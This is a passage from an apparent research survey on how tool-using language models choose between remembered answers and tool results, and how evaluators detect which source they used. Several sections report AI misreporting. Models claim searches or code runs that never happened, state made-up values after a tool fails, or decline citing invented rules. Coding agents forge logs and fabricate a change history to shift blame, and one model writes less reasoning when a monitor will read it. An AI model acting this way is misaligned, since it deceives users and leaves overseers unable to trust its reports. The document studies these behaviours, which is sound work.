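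The conflicts were most frequent in arithmetic and algorithmic problems, where the "memory" answer is a calculation the model did without the tool. The results therefore provide little evidence about recalled facts. The researchers also relied on instructions to separate the two sources. They discarded responses that visibly broke those instructions, but a model's account of what it used may still be wrong.

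In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) found the strongest deference to a tool. Their agents assigned scientific papers to one of 40 subject classes. The tool was a graph neural network, which classifies each paper partly by its citation links to other papers. Agents built on Qwen2.5-7B gave the same class as the network 97.6–99.2% of the time. Coincidence can't explain this agreement, because the agents gave the same answer with and without the tool on only 17–37% of papers. The tool also had a score that indicated when its prediction was likely to be wrong, but the agent made only one call in 83% of cases.

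The agent had little reason to reject the network's answers. Without tools it was right on 16–42% of papers, depending on how similar the linked papers were, while the network was right on 30–71%. Wang and Vemuri argue that deferring to the network still hurt the agent's accuracy, because a different agent that could look up the classes of linked papers reached 81% on the easiest group, against the network's 71%. But the agent using the network couldn't look up those classes, so this comparison doesn't show that it ignored better evidence.

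Near-total agreement does not hold for all models either. Under the same English instructions, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the network 98% of the time, OLMo-2-7B 60% and Mistral 7B 53%. OLMo-2-7B and Mistral 7B were also less accurate (36% and 32%) than the network (49%).

### Why the rates differ so much

Some of the spread comes from the kind of tool. With plausible false values, Gemini 3.7 Flash followed Yang and colleagues' search engine 41% of the time but their code-running tool only 8%. GPT-5.4 nano followed the search engine 83% of the time and the code-running tool 60%. Deferring to a tool on a paper's class or the result of a calculation is also different from giving up a remembered name, because classes and calculation results aren't stored facts.

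Whether a model follows a false value also depends on how the value reaches it, so the older experiments with pasted passages are limited evidence about tools. Six of Yang and colleagues' models followed false calculation results 40.2% of the time when they came from a tool, but 1.8% when the user supplied them. For search, the rates were almost equal, at 75.4% and 77.4%. The models had no tool to call when the user supplied the value, so the set-ups differed in more than presentation. Varlamov and colleagues kept the question and the false value fixed and changed only the description, from a tool's output to a retrieved snippet. When neither source was right, Qwen2.5-7B repeated the false value 35 percentage points less often after this change and Llama 11 points less often, while the other three models showed no clear change.

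One sentence in the prompt can matter more than most differences between models. Under one wording of the MemToC prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept its correct answer 9.3% of the time when the tool's reply was false. Telling it to trust its own knowledge when confident raised this to 50.6%. Rewording the basic instructions also changed each model's rate by 7 to 15 points, enough that Qwen2.5-7B ranked first under one wording and last under another. ToolFailBench's finance prompt, by contrast, steers models away from relying on their own knowledge.

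The plausibility of the false value and the model's confidence explain much of the rest, and they are hard to separate because a value looks implausible only to a model that knows something about the subject. Yang and colleagues' models followed false values least on facts that never change and most on facts that change fast, which fits the idea that models resist better when their knowledge is firmer. But a sensible model would also behave this way, since a surprising reply about a fast-changing fact may reflect a recent change.

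None of these studies sorted its questions by how well known their subjects were. If models keep a remembered answer because they are confident in it, they should follow planted values less often for famous subjects than for obscure ones, but this remains an inference.

### Is a low follow rate a fault?

A model that rejects a false value may be doing what its user wants. If a search result names McLean Stevenson and the model knows that Harry Morgan played the part, it should answer Harry Morgan. A follow rate of zero could come from good judgement or from never reading the tool's replies, and planted falsehoods alone can't show which. Wu and colleagues point out in *ClashEval* that a model could get a perfect score on such a test by always ignoring the document.

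A model that rejects a false value may have recognized the error, or it may tend to ignore documents. To find out which, the evaluator picks questions the model gets wrong from memory, puts the correct value in the tool's reply, and counts how often the model accepts it. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o and Claude Opus both accepted the document about 90% of the time when only the document was right. When only memory was right, GPT-4o still followed the document 61% of the time, while Claude Opus did so 31% of the time. Claude Opus's lower rate therefore reflects a better ability to tell right documents from wrong ones rather than a habit of ignoring documents.

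The same check exposes false improvements. Varlamov and colleagues trained their models to favour whichever source was correct. One method raised Mistral's rate of keeping correct answers by 41.8 points but cut its acceptance of correct replies by 27.6, so the model had mostly learned to rely less on the tool. The same training on Gemma improved both figures, by 17.0 and 5.6 points. Prompts need the same check. When Yang and colleagues prompted six models to compare search results with their own knowledge, the follow rate fell from 75.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy with true results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. Prompting the models to verify conflicting results with further searches lowered the follow rate less, to 70.0%, but did not reduce accuracy.

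A model that rightly keeps "Harry Morgan" when the tool returns a false value has still answered from memory, so its low follow rate is a correct measure of where the answer came from. Testing whether relying on memory was a mistake requires true replies from the tool.

A small, harmless alteration is useful because the model might reject a gross error. Suppose a model remembers a river as 1,142 km long and the tool returns 1,147 km. Published lengths often differ by more than that, so the model has no good reason to think the reply is wrong. If it still answers 1,142, it has probably used its memory without weighing the reply. The scoring has to be exact, because "about 1,140 km" fits both values. The model must also remember the precise figure, which the closed-book run can establish.

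Many well-known facts can't be altered slightly. If the tool's reply names any city other than New Delhi as the capital of India, the error is obvious, and a model that rejects it shows only that it knows the capital. For facts like that, an evaluator has to keep the answer unchanged and change the subject of the question instead.

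## Renamed subjects and facts too new to be memorised

Suppose a database lists New Delhi as the capital of India, and an evaluator changes "India" to the invented name "Velthia" in every record. Nothing in a model's training text connects Velthia with a city, so a model that correctly names its capital has almost certainly read the database. The evaluator can then ask about both countries and compare how often the model calls its tools and how well it scores.

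An evaluator can use three methods to ask for answers the model can't have memorised, which are renaming the subject, inventing a whole set of records, and asking about events that happened after the model's training ended. Each method also changes something other than whether the model can answer from memory.

| Method | What stays the same | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rename real subjects | The links between facts, and the reasoning a question needs | The name no longer helps the model or the search program, though other details may give the subject away |
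| Invent the records | The tool and the way the model calls it | The text may read oddly, and there may be no real version to compare with |
| Ask about recent events | Real text and a real search engine | New facts may be harder to find, and the questions may be harder |

A new name has to fit the rest of the text. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) renamed the subjects of about 6,300 linked pages. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent and Toronto became Metrovale, so the University of Toronto had to become the University of Metrovale. They also had a language model try to identify the real subject behind a renamed page. One version of *HiddenPathQA* (2026) goes further and replaces every name in a network of facts with an ID such as E_1234. The model still sees what type of thing each ID stands for. But the prompt also tells it not to guess what an ID refers to, and that instruction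 could change its behaviour too.

Some tests ask about invented records. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) uses a program to write articles about fictional people from templates, then puts them in a search index. Its questions follow chains of up to seven relationships, such as "the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice". The search tool works as it would with real documents. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) asks for details from fictional company systems, such as the balance of account ACCT-88213-K, which no training text could contain.

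A wrong answer about an invented world is hard to interpret. *SearchGym* (2026) describes agents that met unfamiliar terms in a fictional encyclopedia, stopped searching too early and guessed a generic answer such as "English". They may have searched badly only because the world was strange. To find out, an evaluator needs to test them on the same kind of task about real subjects.

### The same text under a famous and an invented name

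Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, compared real and invented names to find out when models add remembered facts to a text. They chose 995 people whose English Wikipedia articles are among the most viewed, and gave each up to four control names, including an unrelated invented name that matched the person's region and gender. They put the famous name and each of its controls into the same short text about an ordinary person. Three commercial models then labelled the person's occupation, age bracket and country. The prompt told them to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, and otherwise to choose "cannot determine".

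Some texts were silent about all of these attributes: "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden". Others contradicted what the models knew, for example by describing the person as a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. For each kind of text, the shortcut rate is

shortcut rate = p(famous name) − p(invented name)

where p is the share of labels that match the real facts about the famous person. The subtraction removes matches that the model would have produced by guessing.

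| Shortcut rate, in percentage points | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent text, occupation | 17.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Silent text, age bracket | 14.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Silent text, country | 6.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Contradicting text, all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three models recognised 93–99% of the famous names, so ignorance doesn't explain why two of them scored zero on the silent texts. Luna supplied 359 labels that the silent texts didn't support, but 354 of them (98.6%) were true of the famous person, so a grader who checked them against an encyclopedia would have accepted nearly all of them. The control names support the view that Luna was remembering particular people. Names that shared only a first name or a surname with the famous person produced no unsupported labels, and misspelt versions produced them in about 1% of cases.

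Everyone in the sample is famous, so the study can't compare well-known people with obscure ones. There was no clear difference between the most viewed third and the least viewed third. But Luna's shortcut rate for occupation was 30.7 points for people who drew steady attention and 7.3 points for those whose page views came in a single month's spike. People who draw steady attention are probably covered more in the training text, whereas one news story can produce a high yearly total.

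The rate also depends on the prompt. When Wang and Song promised a bonus for every specific label, Luna's rate for occupation rose from 17.0 to 29.3 points. A warning that inaccurate annotators would lose their place raised it to 25.7 points. A reminder that the person might only share a name with a public figure lowered it to zero.

The contrast between silent and contradicting texts suggests that models may answer from memory when the text doesn't give an answer, but seldom when it clearly states one. However, it is easy to read too much into the zeros for contradicting texts. Someone who reads about a plumber in Winnipeg called Sheryl Crow will assume that she is not the singer, so the text doesn't really conflict with what the reader knows. In the tests with planted values, the false claim was about the real subject, and models kept their remembered answer much more often.

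### Changing the names and numbers in a document

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the subject stays recognisable but the document changes the facts about it. They collected 100 documents on famous subjects such as the Apollo programme and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictional versions of every document by replacing names, numbers and dates, following rules that kept each version coherent, so that totals still added up and events stayed in order. They gave the models a document and one question, and told them to use only the document.

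Nine models scored 1.3 to 5.3 points lower on the fictional versions than on the originals. The drop was 6.5 to 8.1 points on questions that needed reasoning and whose right answer changed with the document.

If the models had been answering from memory, their errors should often have repeated the original fact. Tighidet and colleagues also report a shortcut rate, but theirs is the share of errors that did this. When names, numbers and dates were all replaced, it was 1.0–3.2% on the reasoning questions. That is weak evidence against recall, because the new names gave the models no cue to recall the original facts. So the researchers repeated the test on four models, keeping the real names and changing only the numbers and dates. A document about the Apollo programme still named it but might give a different year, so the model had a cue to recall the true one. The rate was still only 1.95–3.22%.

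A share of errors can't be compared with Wang and Song's 17 points, which is a share of all labels. If a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 100 wrong, and repeats the original fact in three of those, it does so in 3% of its errors but only 0.3% of its answers.

The 1.95–3.22% is also an average over questions. For each question, Tighidet and colleagues calculated the share of the model's errors that repeated the original fact, counting a question with no errors as zero. If a model made errors on only a third of the questions, an average of 3% would mean 9% on those questions. But answers that repeat the original fact can't make up a larger share of all answers to a question than of the wrong ones, so even the model with the highest figure of the four repeated the original fact in at most 3.22% of its answers to these questions. These models rarely substitute the remembered value when a document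 clearly states a different one and the prompt says to use it.

Most of the drop in accuracy must therefore have another cause, which the study doesn't identify. Familiar names may make it easier to keep track of who did what, or the models may have seen the original passages in training. Even on questions whose right answer stayed the same, accuracy fell by 4.5 points for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B when only the numbers and dates were changed, and by 3.8 points for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct when only the names were changed. The accuracy of a related OLMo model didn't fall more on documents whose names were more frequent in the training text. A gap in accuracy between real and invented versions therefore doesn't directly measure how often a model answers from memory.

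### From a supplied text to a tool

Both studies put the altered text in the prompt. A model with a tool sees that text only if it calls the tool, so applying these results to tool use is an inference. If the altered Apollo document were available only through a search engine, a model could skip the search and give the true date from memory. *MemoReason*'s low rate of repeated facts doesn't measure how often that would happen.

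The results are more relevant to what a model does after a call. A tool reply that states a value resembles a text with clear evidence, and an empty reply resembles a silent text. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* covers eight kinds of failed reply, including one that reports a successful query with no matching rows. Because the accounts are fictional, any balance the model then gives is made up. Testing the same failures with questions about famous subjects would show whether models answer from memory when a tool fails, as Luna did with silent texts.

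Renaming can also change whether the model calls the tool. Gemma-4-E4B searched more often for obscure subjects than for popular ones, so an invented name might prompt a search that the real name wouldn't. An evaluator therefore needs to report the call rate for both the real and invented names, because a difference in scores could come from the extra calls, the lack of a memorised answer or both.

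To build training data for an agent that combines a database with web search, Yoon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HybridResearcher*, had large models solve practice questions that were meant to need both. They kept the runs that ended in a correct answer, and in 79.5% of those the model never ran a substantive database query. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to memory, and note that names in real databases are often famous. They also point out that a model can skip a step when the question gives away what the step was meant to find, so memory may not explain every case. The share could differ if runs with wrong answers were included.

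For questions that start from a database, the researchers keep the real name and invent the facts about it. The model has to query the database to find the name, then search for the invented facts. The researchers state these facts, using invented words, in documents they place in the search index among real web pages, along with near-copies that get one detail wrong. The name can still prompt the model to remember something, but that won't answer the question.

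### Agents in a renamed world

Gu and colleagues measured the gap between real and invented versions of the same pages when models retrieve the text themselves. They wrote the pages with invented names, then changed the names back to the real ones, so both sets have the same sentences and links. They built 1,000 navigation tasks from these pages, and 1,200 questions that each require facts from several pages.

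In a navigation task, an agent starts on one page, such as Geoffrey Hinton's, and has to reach another, such as Ryan Reynolds's, in at most 30 steps. It has one tool for clicking a link and another for going back. In these results for GPT-5 mini, the question scores measure word overlap with the right answer (F1), and the navigation scores are the share of target pages reached.

| Task | Real names | Invented names | Gap in points |
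|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, closed-book | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
| Questions, one round of retrieval | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
| Questions, retrieval between reasoning steps | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 |
| Questions, right documents in the prompt | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |
| Navigation, agent sees only links | 50.8 | 19.8 | 31.0 |
| Navigation, agent also sees page text | 52.3 | 30.6 | 21.7 |

All six models that Gu and colleagues tested navigated better with real names, by 9 to 22 points when they could read the pages. An agent can reach the target only by clicking, so skipped tool calls can't explain the difference. The models seem to use memory to choose which links to follow. One agent, trying to reach the Brussels metropolitan area, reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and so probably links to pages about Brussels, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. In 35% of its steps, GPT-5 mini mentioned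 something it had not yet seen, even when it could read the page text.

In the question task, the gap disappeared once the right documents were in the prompt, and the other three models tested scored 5 to 10 points higher with invented names. The questions were therefore no harder to reason about in the invented world. Part of the gap arose because documents were harder to find under invented names. A single round of retrieval found 56% of the needed documents under real names and 45% under invented ones, and the search program relied on a language model to index the pages. But GPT-5 mini's score fell by half, while the share of documents found fell by only a fifth. With real names, the model could probably fill in a missing document from memory, as Luna did with missing occupations.

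*MemoReason* also put the documents in the prompt but found lower scores for invented versions. The results may differ because *MemoReason*'s originals were published passages, which the models may have partly memorised, whereas Gu and colleagues generated new text for both versions.

The size of a gap also depends on how much of a benchmark a model can answer from memory. *MemGym* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the notes that agents keep as they work, using research questions built from academic search results. When the questions used real names, leading models scored 0.70–0.85 out of 1 from their training alone. After the researchers replaced names, numbers and years throughout, models without the notes scored near zero.

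None of these experiments gave a model a free choice between answering from memory and querying a renamed database. Gu and colleagues' agents had to click, and a fixed procedure ran the retrieval for their questions. The gaps measure how much memory helps an agent that uses its tools, but not how often a model would answer without using them.

### Facts newer than the model

Recent facts can be used without inventing names, and they suit tests of live search engines. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) draws its questions from fresh news because leading models, without looking anything up, score 62.5% on SimpleQA and 82.9% on TriviaQA, two widely used sets of factual questions.

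*LiveSearchBench* (2025) offers an unusually direct comparison between new and older facts. Each of its two question sets asks about facts that were added or changed between two snapshots of Wikidata taken a few months apart. One set covers late 2021, which the models' training text probably included, and the other covers mid-2025, which came after that text. Each set has 300 questions, with the same mix of three difficulty levels. The search rows below use versions of the models that were trained to search, using a method called Search-R1.

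| Correct answers | 2021 facts | 2025 facts | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, no search | 17.0% | 3.3% | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, with search | 44.9% | 18.8% | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, no search | 20.9% | 7.0% | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, with search | 54.8% | 28.4% | 26.4 |

The loss of memorised answers is unlikely to explain the whole drop with search. Qwen2.5 14B lost 26.4 points, but it could answer only 20.9% of the 2021 questions from memory. Memory may also have helped it write better queries about older subjects, but the new facts were probably harder to find too. Single-fact questions should be the easiest, and for 2021 they were, but for 2025 the same model with search answered 29% of them and 38% of those that combine several clues. The researchers suggest that many of the single facts concerned rare or new subjects with little coverage, and that the extra clues helped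 the search engine find the right page. They acknowledge that the two sets may also differ in difficulty by chance.

The researchers conclude that retrieval helps more with new facts. This is true in relative terms, since adding standard retrieval multiplied the 14-billion-weight Qwen model's score by 2.5 on the 2021 questions and by 3.8 on the 2025 ones. But the absolute gain fell from 32 points on the older questions to 20 on the newer ones. All the models tested were small by current standards (3 to 14 billion weights), so stronger search agents may lose less on new facts.

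A drop on recent facts, like the one in *LiveBrowseComp*, can therefore come from both the loss of memorised answers and worse search. An evaluator can separate the two by checking whether the search tool returns the answer for a good query and excluding the questions where it doesn't. A closed-book run is still necessary because models can guess some new facts. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model got 7% of the 2025 questions right without searching.

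New facts also stop working as tests once models have trained on them. Gu and colleagues give the example of MuSiQue, a 2021 set of questions designed to be unanswerable without the accompanying text. Llama 3.3 70B now scores over 26% on it without that text. Renamed records can also leak into training data once someone publishes them, but an evaluator can generate new names without waiting for new events.

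## What transcripts and citations reveal

The earlier tests change what the model can find or what the question is about. An evaluator can also read the transcript of an unaltered run, the full record of the question, the model's text, its tool calls and the tools' replies. This works on runs that have already happened. A transcript can show for certain that a model skipped its tool or described a search it never ran. But when a tool's reply agrees with what the model remembers, the transcript usually can't show which one the answer came from.

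### Four checks on one transcript

Here is an invented run about a very well-known subject.

1. A user asks when the Golden Gate Bridge opened, how many miles long it is, and for how many years it had the world's longest suspension span.
2. The model writes in its reasoning that the bridge opened in 1937, then requests a search for "Golden Gate Bridge 1937 length record".
3. The application runs the search and returns one page. According to the page, the bridge opened in 1937, is 8,981 feet long, and held the record until 1964.
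4. The model answers that the bridge opened in 1937, is 1.7 miles long and held the record for 27 years. It cites the page, and adds that it also looked up the date in the bridge authority's records.

An evaluator can run four checks on each part of the answer.

| Part of the answer | Did a call run that could have supplied it? | Is the value in the reply? | Had the model written it before the reply? | Does the cited page support it? |
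|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1937 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1.7 miles long | Yes | No | No | Yes, after conversion |
| Held the record for 27 years | Yes | No | No | Yes, after subtraction |
| Looked up the authority's records | No | No | No | No |

The last claim is false, because the model made only one call, a web search. This is the firmest conclusion an evaluator can draw from a transcript, provided they read the application's log of executed calls and not the model's own account of them.

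The length and the 27 years produce false alarms because a program that looks for exact matches would find neither in the reply, even though 8,981 feet is 1.7 miles and 1964 − 1937 = 27. Paraphrases cause the same problem. If a page describes a bridge as "closed to vehicles" and the model reports that cars can't cross it, the program may find no matching words.

The opening date shows the opposite error. It matches the reply, but the model wrote it before reading anything, so this part of the search was a confirming search, which only the third check catches. *LiveBrowseComp* uses a broader version of this check, tracing where queries came from. If the model had searched for "Golden Gate Bridge" without first writing the date, the remembered date would have passed every check as a retrieved one. Such misses are probably most common for well-known subjects, because memory and the reply usually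 agree on them.

### Matching values automatically

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) presents a program that runs similar checks on agents with simulated weather, calendar, medical and retail tools. Most of these tools always return the same reply to the same inputs, so the program can work out what a correct call would have returned. It accepts a value in the answer if the value appears in that reply or in the question, or follows from the reply by a unit conversion or a simple calculation such as an average. It ignores replies to the wrong call, so Manchester's temperature doesn't support an answer about London.

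When Gurram stopped accepting calculated values, such as averages and ranges, the share of runs that passed fell only slightly, from 46.8% to 45.0%. The drop would presumably be larger for questions that need more arithmetic.

A cruder rule, which withheld any answer containing a number missing from every reply, did much worse. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld 62 answers, but in a comparison run without the rule, the model got only 24% of those tasks wrong, against 56% of all tasks. The scoring behind these figures was rough, but the rule clearly did badly partly because it treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported values.

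People who don't see the tool's replies can't reliably tell whether an agent used its tools either. Three annotators judged 100 runs against short descriptions of the tasks, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and all agreed on 91. Yet they accepted eight runs in which the agent had executed no tool and had only described a plausible result. A scorer that looked for words from the description gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.4%, while the checking program gave the same runs 5.6%.

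### Claims of tool use that never happened

*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes chat logs from ordinary use in which a model presented invented output as the result of running code, or claimed to have visited a link. In other conversations, the model gave the result of a short piece of code or algebra without saying how it obtained it. Some users may have been testing the model with trivial arithmetic, but correct answers to easy sums are the least useful for telling whether a program ran.

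Gurram measured how often 13 models, most of them now old, reported a tool's result when no call had run. A fixed rule gave the lower of two estimates, and a language model acting as judge gave the higher one, catching cases that the rule missed.

| Model | Runs with a tool call | Reported a result without a call (rule) | Same, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3 8B | 37% | 42.5% | 48.5% |
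| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5% | 38.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.5% | 18.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 85% | 11.0% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The software that ran the agents caused much of this. In 462 of the 469 runs where a commercial model executed no call, the model had written a call and a final answer together, without waiting for the tool's reply. The software gave priority to the final answer and ended the run before the call could execute. Qwen2.5-14B made calls in 61% of runs with this software and 93.5% with a standard function-calling interface, so the rates in the table may not apply to other products.

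These answers also didn't come from memory. No training text contains the simulated patients' records, so the models made the values up. With a famous subject, the same behaviour could produce a correct answer from memory and a false account of its source.

Gurram also ran four OpenAI models on 80 other tasks each, with real and simulated tools, and found similar rates of 11.6% and 13.8%. But this test counted any confident answer without a successful tool call as a fabrication, even if the model answered correctly from memory and never claimed to have searched.

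The best figures for a current model are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). One test gives the model tasks that normally need a search, makes the search tool unavailable, and counts how often the model's final message fails to disclose this. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 77.8% of the time and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, 1.6%. Elsewhere the card reports a tenfold difference, perhaps because OpenAI later updated some of its tests. In a second test, on coding tasks, Sol made misleading statements about its work four times as often as Astra. Those include false reports of completed actions and of access to tools.

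OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke such statements and ran both tests without the instructions its products use to discourage them, so real users should see lower rates. A model can also fail the search test without making a false claim, if it answers from memory and doesn't mention the missing search, even when the answer is right. That omission matters almost as much as a false claim for judging where answers come from, because the user may well assume that the model looked the answer up.

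A tool call can also run and return nothing usable. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* reports that 14.1% of responses in such cases were dishonest, meaning that the model either stated a value the tool's reply couldn't support or declined to answer and cited an invented rule or limitation. None were dishonest when the tool returned an error, but the rate reached 45.3% when the reply was labelled "ok" and its value was missing, outdated or damaged. An evaluator who checked only that a call had run would miss all of these dishonest responses.

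A model can even write fake versions of the evidence an evaluator is looking for. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists 53 incidents in which coding agents forged records such as terminal logs, and 86 in which they claimed without evidence to have done something. After one agent caused a crash, it invented a history of code changes to shift the blame. These counts come from a collection of incidents, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

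### Citations for answers the model already had

A citation is correct if the cited page supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on that page to make the statement. The citation for 1937 in the invented run is correct, but it may not be faithful, because the model had the date before it saw the page.

Anyone can check whether a citation is correct by opening the page. Checking whether it is faithful, meaning that the model took its answer from the page, requires a second run with a different value planted there. If the date on the page is changed from 1937 to 1936 and the model still answers 1937 and cites the page, it didn't take the date from there, and the citation is now incorrect as well.

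If the model switches to 1936, this shows that the page can override its memory, but not that the model needed the page when the two agreed, since either could have supplied the answer. Deleting the page has a similar weakness, because the agents in *LiveBrowseComp* often abandoned answers they could produce without tools when their searches found no support.

Counting supported statements will overstate how much a model learned from its sources when it already knew some of what they say. In the Italian shopping questions, for example, GPT-5.5 often typed a brand's name into its query before it had seen any source. Sometimes an evaluator can't match statements to sources, as in Rao and Callison-Burch's bibliography study.

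An unfaithful citation to a correct page is still useful because the user can verify the statement with it. An unfaithful citation does more harm when the remembered fact is out of date and the model cites a page on the right subject that doesn't support it. A check for correctness would catch that error.

### Looking for recall in 72 transcripts

The invented run is short enough to read by hand, but an agent that works for hours produces too much text for that. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) used another model to read such transcripts. They gave four coding agents up to 12 hours to rebuild one of three published biology tools. The agents received training data and either the abstract or the full text of the tool's paper. They had no internet access, so they could only reproduce other details of the original from memory or by working out the same solution independently.

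Claude Sonnet 4.6 then searched the 72 transcripts for recalled details. It was told to label a run as clear evidence of recall only if the agent accurately reproduced several non-obvious details, and to ignore standard choices and anything in the supplied paper. A separate program measured how much of each agent's code matched the original exactly in stretches of at least 25 tokens.

| Tool | Clear recall | Suggestive | No evidence | Highest average code overlap for any agent |
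|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProteinMPNN (2022) | 7 | 10 | 7 | 6.3% |
| RFdiffusion3 (2025) | 0 | 4 | 20 | 0.3% |
| A closed-source tool for designing molecules | 0 | 3 | 21 | – |

The concentration on ProteinMPNN makes sense, since it is the oldest of the three tools and the one other researchers have copied most. Popularity seems to matter here much as it does for facts, although three tools are too few to establish a trend.

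Some of the flags are probably mistakes. All seven flags for the other two tools were for a single agent, Qwen3.8-2.4T, and none were clear. The judge flagged 14 of the 36 runs where the agent had the full paper, but only 10 of the 36 where it had just the abstract. The judge may have mistaken some details from the paper for things the agent remembered. That could explain the three flags for the closed-source tool, which were all in runs with the full paper.

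The overlap measure and the judge agree only in part. Claude Opus 5 had a 6.3% overlap when it worked from the ProteinMPNN abstract, and the judge flagged all three of those runs. The judge also flagged five of Qwen's six ProteinMPNN runs, where the overlap was at most 0.2%. Both methods could be right, because an agent can remember a design choice and write its own code for it.

Neither method shows how much memory helped. When Opus 5 had the full ProteinMPNN paper instead of the abstract, its overlap fell to 1.6%, but its tool's score rose from 101.0% to 109.5% of the original's. Muthupandiyan and colleagues therefore describe the evidence of memorisation as moderate for ProteinMPNN and slight for the other two, and draw no conclusion about its effect on performance.

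A model can also score well by copying existing answers, without recalling them from memory or doing the real work. For RFdiffusion3, GPT-5.6 Sol matched the original's score, but 86–98% of the protein structures it returned were near-copies of known ones. It had built a lookup table, presumably from the 51,000 structures in its training data folder. The judge found no sign of recall in those runs and was probably right.

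### What the written reasoning can't show

Language models vary in how reliably they judge. Gurram compared 17 combinations of judge and prompt with the human annotators. Agreement ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and rewording the prompt alone could change a single judge's score by 0.23 to 0.39. Those judges saw only the task descriptions, so better information would probably have helped them. In *ReproBAIT*, the judge was weaker than the agents it assessed, and there are no human labels to show how often it erred. ToolFailBench's labels don't record where an answer came from.

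Even a perfect judge can read only what the model wrote, and the evaluator may not have all of it. The third check, whether a value appeared before the first reply, relies mostly on the model's reasoning, which developers often keep private. When the safety organisation Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, it could read Astra's reasoning but not GPT-5.6 Sol's, and had to use an older model for part of its comparison. Without the reasoning, an evaluator can look for early values only in the search queries and any text shown to the user.

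Even if a transcript included all of a model's reasoning, the lack of an early mention of 1937 would be only weak evidence that the date came from the page, because a model can recall a date without writing anything first. OpenAI found that Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could, including tasks that demand an immediate numerical answer. Astra also has more control over what its reasoning contains. In one test, it wrote less reasoning when told that a monitor would read it.

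Those findings come from tests for misbehaviour, some of which told the model to evade detection. An agent that answers with a bridge's opening date from memory has no obvious reason to hide that it did so, though a model can leave something out without a motive. Muthupandiyan and colleagues also see no obvious reason for their coding agents to hide what they remember. OpenAI uses a monitor to judge whether a model's thoughts about being graded affected its behaviour, but warns that this judgement is "not causal" and rests on interpreting the written reasoning.

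A model that writes "according to the page, the bridge opened in 1937" describes the page accurately, but it could have written the sentence whether or not it needed the page. A mention of the date before the tool replies is better evidence, because the model must already have had the date. Without such a mention, researchers have to look at the model's activations or change its training.

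## What inside the model and in its training decides the call

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 questions and has checked which of them a model can answer without tools. The researcher gives the model each question, stops it before it writes anything, and records its activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property from those numbers, in this case whether the model needs the tool. The simplest kind gives each activation a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

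p(need) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of the probe's weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training the probe sets w and b but leaves the model unchanged. If the probe predicts well on new questions, the activations contain information about whether the model needs a tool before it writes anything. Wu and colleagues trained a small network of this sort to decide when to search.

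### Reading the need for a tool

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents When2Tool, a benchmark with 18 environments. Each environment has a set of similar tasks at three levels of difficulty, and tools that can solve them.

| What the model must judge | Easy example | Hard example |
|---|---|---|
| Can it calculate this? | 20 + 20 | The product of two numbers in the billions |
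| Does it know this? | The capital of France | The coolant class of "Taskforce Nimbus-73", which is fictional |
| Can it follow these steps reliably? | The output of a one-line program | The output of a program that repeats 20 times |

Without tools, six open models correctly answered an average of 69% of the easy tasks, 54% of the medium ones and 16% of the hard ones. When the models had tools, they used them even on easy tasks. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

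Sun and colleagues counted a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one. They trained a probe for each model on 900 tasks and tested it on 2,250 others. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probes ranked the two correctly 89–96% of the time.

The researchers then let the probe choose the first sentence of the model's response, which announced either a direct answer or the need for a tool. The model continued from there. They compared this with telling the model in the prompt to use fewer tools. These are averages over the six models:

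| Method | Change in calls per task | Change in accuracy (points) | Change on hard tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: use tools only if necessary | −0.06 | −1.0 | −1.9 |
| Prompt: tools are expensive, use them sparingly | −0.46 | −8.4 | −11.1 |
| Prompt: use no tools | −0.71 | −28.7 | −41.4 |
| Probe writes the first sentence | −0.48 | −1.7 | −0.8 |

Asking models to use tools sparingly removed about as many calls as the probe did but lowered accuracy five times as much, because it removed more of the calls that hard tasks needed. The probe raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 83.1% to 88.3% but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 79.5% to 69.7%.

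The probe also chose calls better than asking the model whether it could manage without tools. At about 0.76 calls per task, Qwen3-4B got 90.4% of tasks right when the probe chose and 87.1% when the model was asked. Having a model reason about whether it needed a tool before acting sometimes lowered accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B wrote that it would call a tool but never produced a valid call, and its accuracy fell to 47.9%.

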